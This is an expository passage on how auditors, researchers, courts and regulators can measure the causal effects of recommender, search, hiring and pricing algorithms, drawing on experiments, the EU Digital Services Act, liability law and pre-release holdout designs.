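The first model learns from users who saw the video without promotion, and predicts that 30% of users will watch it. The app promotes the video accordingly, and 45% watch. The company retrains the model, which now predicts 45%, and 52.5% watch. After more rounds, the prediction and the share who watch both settle at 60%. An auditor who tested the model's accuracy would find a perfect forecast of demand, but half of the viewing comes from the app's own promotion.

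Computer scientists call the study of such systems performative prediction. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a point like the 60% stable because retraining the model on the data it generates gives the same model again. They compare this to an echo chamber, since the data never contradict the model. Under some technical conditions, retraining settles at such a point if people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Other predictions make themselves false, as when a navigation app reports that a road is clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

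A platform can therefore become more accurate by learning what people like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far a platform could steer people. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that it could produce by changing its algorithm:

P = max over algorithms f of { average over people u of E[ distance( z(u), z_f(u) ) ] }

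Here z(u) is what person u does under the current algorithm and z_f(u) is what the same person would do under f. The auditor has to specify which people, behaviour and alternative algorithms to consider.

P is the largest effect that any of the platform's possible algorithms could have, so measuring the effect of one algorithm gives a lower bound on P without testing them all. For example, if swapping the first two items on everyone's list would cut the click rate of the item that used to be first by 5 percentage points, the platform's performative power over clicks is at least 5 points. Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's click rate. The result assumes no spillovers between viewers. It measures what a platform could do, not what it has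 done or whether anyone was harmed, since a search engine could use great power to put the most useful result first.

### Moving the top search result

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power for search engines. The experiment relates to a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service and demoting rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

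The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid the ads and shopping boxes, or combined these changes. This took about 40 milliseconds. If a user repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement so that they wouldn't notice a change. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, about 99% of them on Google.

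The first result received 43% of clicks in Google's own order and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a fall of 44%. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, the top result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower and below ads and boxes than when it stayed first without them.

The order of the results affected clicks, so users were not clicking only according to fixed preferences. But Google's ranking also reflects relevance, since its first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did when the extension put them there. The clicks on a top result therefore come partly from its relevance and partly from its position, and only the experiment separates the two.

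Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors coming when it ranks first or second. If demotion and added boxes reduced those clicks by about 53%, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The Commission's decision reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place move, which makes the rough size of the effect more credible. A permanent change could have a different effect. People may click the first result because Google's ranking has usually served them well, and if Google kept putting worse results first, they might learn to look further down.

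### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

Feedback can also reverse the intended effect of a change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., raised the videos' ranking scores for each chosen user until one appeared in their feed. About 18% of the chosen users received one, compared with 2% of the rest.

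Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, the chosen users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the others, and 2.18% more overall. After adjustment for the many who never received a video, late-night use nearly doubled among those who received one because of the campaign. That is a surprisingly large response to a single clip under 30 seconds, so a replication would be valuable.

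The effect also outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, though the difference in total use had disappeared after about six. Luo and colleagues explain this in two steps. The videos exposed people to celebrity content that their feeds had been undersupplying, and they stayed to watch more. Their reactions then gave the recommender new training data, which changed what it showed them.

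The later feeds fit this account. In the following eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, anime a 2.5% larger share, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The largest gains were in categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see. People also watched more of what the app recommended in almost every category, but these increases did not follow the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the videos simply advertised celebrity content.

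Retraining therefore mainly explains why the effect lasted, not why use rose, and the researchers inferred it without observing the model's updates. A new habit is another possible explanation, since people who began staying up later might watch more games at 3 a.m., which would shift the feed. Luo and colleagues also cannot rule out that the videos made people fonder of the app, although time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not promote, stayed the same.

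The recommender learns from all its users together, so the campaign may also have moved the control group's feeds in the same direction. As with the landlords who followed the market, this spillover would make the measured effect too small. The researchers expect the bias to be limited because the campaign changed about one in 400 daily recommendations for a tenth of users.

### Creators who write for the ranking

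Creators also respond to a ranking by changing the length, subject or style of what they post. A trial that gives a new ranking to a few users misses this response because those users and the control group see the work of the same creators.

Suppose that without ranking, 10% of posts on a platform would be angry. A ranking that rewards anger leads creators to write more angry posts, so that they make up 20% of all posts and 26% of the ranked feed. A trial that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed compares 26% with 20% and finds an effect of 6 points, but the full effect is 16 points, because only 10% of posts would be angry without ranking. The trials that changed individual users' feeds on Facebook and X have the same limit, since people on the chronological feed were still reading posts by creators who had adapted to the ranked one.

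The same problem makes a new algorithm hard to test. If only 1% of users have it, creators have little reason to adapt, and the model trains mostly on behaviour that the old algorithm shaped. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe examples from Roblox, the gaming platform where they work. Tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect before launch, but later analyses found an improvement, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to the ranking also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes on the platform could have contributed to the later results.

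They suggest increasing the share of users on the new algorithm in stages, including a 50/50 split, to see whether the effect grows. This is cheap, but at 50/50 half the platform is still running the old algorithm. Training each version only on its own group's data would make the comparison fairer, but they warn that this can be prohibitively expensive.

Another option is to divide creators as well as users, so that each group of users sees only its own group of creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) used this design on a platform where creators upload over 4 million videos a day, because an ordinary trial could not measure the effects on creators. The design leaves fewer posts to recommend to each user. In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), users whose feeds drew on 10% of creators engaged less with new posts than users whose feeds drew on 70%. Initial views hardly changed, but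 the number of posts people watched to the end fell most. An auditor who compared an isolated group with the rest of the platform could mistake this loss for an effect of the new ranking, so the old and new rankings need equally small catalogues.

Isolation also gives creators a smaller audience to adapt to, and they need time to notice what the ranking rewards. A platform could instead change the ranking for several months in whole countries where creators mostly serve a national audience, but it would then have only a few countries to compare.

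## What auditors are allowed to see and what they must prove

Most of these methods need something that only the company can supply, such as a model to replay, a list of adoption dates or control over who gets the system. An auditor's conclusions therefore depend on what the company or the law makes available. The table is ordered from the least access to the most. In a randomised holdout, the company keeps the system away from a group chosen by chance.

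| Access | Question the auditor can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as posted prices or a test account's feed | Does the system treat two otherwise identical ads or accounts differently? | How real people respond |
| The right to query the model | Would another name or an older version have changed the score? | Whether anyone acts on the score |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and versions | How did the system treat the people it assessed, job by job? | What the alternative would have decided |
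| Adoption dates and override records | Did outcomes change when the system arrived, and did staff follow it? | Whether adopters would have changed anyway |
| The power to require a randomised holdout | How much did the system change outcomes? | Why it did, and any spillover onto the holdout |

More access to a system's internals doesn't always help auditors measure its effects. Neither source code nor training data would show what a landlord would have charged without the software. The researchers who reordered feeds with browser extensions never saw a platform's code, but they could measure effects because they controlled who saw what. The pymetrics study could not measure effects because it had no human baseline, despite having millions of logged decisions.

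### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Every service in the group must undergo an independent audit each year and publish a version of the report.

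Researchers who study systemic risks in the EU can also apply for data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, or a national regulator can vet them for access to internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets the rules for the second route. Researchers can request results from a platform's own experiments, but they can't order new ones. Some platforms have been slow to comply. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and data access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

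The audits have been weak on algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The accounting firms EY and KPMG followed a standard that borrows its techniques from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed staff and checked whether a control worked at one moment, although a recommender keeps changing as it retrains.

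One of the platforms' duties was to let users change how the recommender works. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but gave no figure for the effect. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the options existed and were easy to reach, and its two reports are nearly identical. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders during the year, and reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and her co-authors found that auditors who admitted such limits gave negative verdicts, while unsupported claims received positive ones. This pattern gives auditors a reason not to examine platforms too closely.

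The reviewers read only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may contain better evidence. Platforms published a new round of reports in late 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) have made them searchable in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

Even a thorough audit of this kind would not measure a causal effect. A platform can pass by giving users a working way to turn off its ranking, though nobody has measured how the ranking affects people who leave it on.

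Simulated users can test behaviour that a review of documents would miss. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, but one was presented as a minor's and the other as an adult's. Ads bought through TikTok's own system showed no sign of the interest-based targeting of minors that the Act forbids. Promotional videos by influencers and brands, which the Act does not count as advertisements, matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as the bought ads matched the adults'. The study used only three pairs, and its accounts could not show what real teenagers would have watched or bought otherwise.

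### Why an impact ratio is not a cause

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates hiring tools. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main result is each group's impact ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

The ratio can fall even when the software treats each applicant exactly as before. Suppose 100 people from group A apply for a job and the software invites 30 of them to interview, while 50 people from group B apply and it invites 15. Both rates are 30%, so the ratio is 1. The employer then advertises more widely, and another 50 people from group B apply, of whom the software invites 5 because fewer have the experience it looks for. Group B's rate falls to 20% and the ratio to 0.67, although 20 people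 from group B now have interviews instead of 15.

An auditor also cannot tell from the ratio whether the tool made things worse. To find out, the auditor would need recruiters to judge a random share of the applicants.

A vendor's pooled average can also hide failing jobs, as it did at pymetrics. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote that study, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take an audit's finding "at face value".

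### What a court asks

Someone who sues for compensation usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act. The defendant's incentives are not a defense in themselves. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that an event can have several but-for causes, and that an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. Many American courts relax the test when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm.

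Sometimes the defendant has to prove the counterfactual. Under American employment law, a worker can win by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision. The employer then avoids damages if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Disparate impact claims require less proof about causes. The applicants must show that a particular practice, such as a screening test, produces a gap in selection rates. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Neither side has to establish whether the gap began with the software, earlier recruiters or unequal schooling, and the employer cannot defend the practice merely by showing that recruiters would have done worse. Comparison matters only at the last step, where applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a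 smaller gap. For the invented employer, that might be the same software trained to predict job performance. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

Price-fixing law makes a similar division. A government can win by proving that competitors agreed on prices, without showing that prices rose. Tenants who want damages must show that they overpaid, and the RealPage settlements did not decide whether they did.

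### Europe's presumption of causation

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) eases the burden of proof for some harms and treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose manufacturer is liable without fault. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and the old directive continues to govern products placed on the market before that date.

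A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. Several rules make this easier:

1. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, for instance because it lacks the logging that the law requires.
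3. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. *Liability for defective products*, a European Parliament summary, says a court "may" apply the fourth rule, but Article 10 of the directive requires the court to apply it once the conditions are met.

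If nobody knows what would have happened without the software, a claimant normally loses, but wins if one of the directive's presumptions applies. A manufacturer's best possible rebuttal would be a randomised holdout, so the directive gives companies some reason to run one. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage, which fits the earlier point that joint causes don't divide into shares.

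However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. Financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger liability, so the directive does not help a tenant charged a higher rent or a rejected job applicant. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a user might argue that an app's design caused their depression. A court would then have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or in the information it carried, because information is not a product under the directive.

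Claimants will depend on national laws, not all of which are ready. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had not yet put a government bill before parliament as of 4 December.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, including some over discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

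### Reading collusion from a pricing policy

Competition authorities often have only a history of prices, which shows what an algorithm did but not how it would have responded to a price cut that never happened. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose giving authorities more than a price history but less than full disclosure of code and training data. The authority would query a frozen copy of each firm's pricing policy and record its response to every possible situation.

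Suppose two firms can each charge a low, middle or high price and respond only to the last pair of prices. Each of the nine possible pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so the auditor can draw the policies as a map of nine points with an arrow from each. If the firms compete, all nine arrows point to the pair where both charge the low price. If they collude, both charge the high price until one deviates. The seven pairs in which the firms are not both charging the high price or both charging the low price lead to the low-price pair, which punishes the deviation, and that pair leads back to the high-price pair. The algorithm in the laboratory pricing game behaved this way.

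The auditor can tell the two maps apart without knowing costs, demand or even which price is which:

| | Competing firms | Colluding firms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that lead directly to the final resting point, including itself | 9 | 2 |
| Most pairs whose route there passes through any one other pair | 1 | 8 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 simulated pairs of learning algorithms with 15 prices each. They scored collusion by profit, with 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. The first measure had a correlation of −0.67 with that score, and the second had a correlation of +0.67. The signs were the same with a different learning algorithm.

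The draft presents its method as a screen, not a finding of collusion. It has no cut-off score, and a bottleneck in the map may come from an operational constraint rather than collusion. The screen also misses firms that punish a deviation forever, because their maps look competitive. The number of situations grows quickly, from 759,375 for five firms with 15 possible prices each and a memory of one period to about 577 billion with a memory of two periods. The authority would also have to verify that the copy it queried is the one in use.

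The screen would probably not help much with rent-setting software. Separate algorithms need punishments to keep each other from undercutting, but a single vendor that set rents for everyone could recommend the high price in every situation. All nine arrows would then point to the same pair of prices, and the map would have the same shape as it does under competition.

Even a perfect map would not show how much the algorithms added to prices.

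### What a regulator could require before release

Companies could easily create much of the missing evidence before they release a system, but they cannot recover it afterwards. None of the rules described above requires them to create it.

The first requirement could be a phased release in random order. Suppose a vendor of pricing software divides its cities into four groups and launches in one group every six months. Because the order is random, landlords' expectations of a boom can't determine which cities go first. The first group has the software for 18 months before the last group gets it, long enough to detect an effect that takes about a year to appear, as one did at German petrol stations. The vendor has to randomize whole cities because one landlord's use of the software can affect rents at other buildings nearby.

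Once the last group has the software, no group without it remains for comparison. A permanent holdout solves this, and auditors can also use it to track a system that changes with each update. For hiring, Bana similarly suggests that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and see how they fare, which would also show whether the people it rejects could have done the job.

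The holdout has to be large enough to detect a real difference. Suppose the invented employer gets 5,000 applicants from group B and sends a random tenth of them to its recruiters. The software invites 20% of the rest, and the recruiters invite 24% of their 500. The expected z is 2.1, just above the threshold of 1.96, so the test would miss the 4-point difference more than four times in ten. With only 500 applicants from group B, the expected z would be 0.7. Small employers would therefore need their vendor to run one holdout across many clients, with separate results for each type of job.

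A regulator could also require dated records of every version of a system, detailed enough to replay it. Such records would have let outsiders check how far Meta's 63 emergency changes affected its election trial. Override records should include what the manager planned before seeing the recommendation. If the manager had already settled on $1,840 and the software then recommended $1,840, an ordinary log would show an accepted recommendation, even though the recommendation had no effect. Recorded plans are an imperfect substitute for a holdout, since a manager who expects the software to set the rent has little reason to think hard about it.

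Companies can reasonably object that a holdout denies some people a better system only after someone has shown that the system is better, and a holdout is the most direct way to show that. Cost is a stronger objection, especially for employers whose recruiters cannot read every application. A regulator could limit the requirement to systems that affect many people, and let employers screen the holdout group with whatever they would use without the system, such as a keyword filter.
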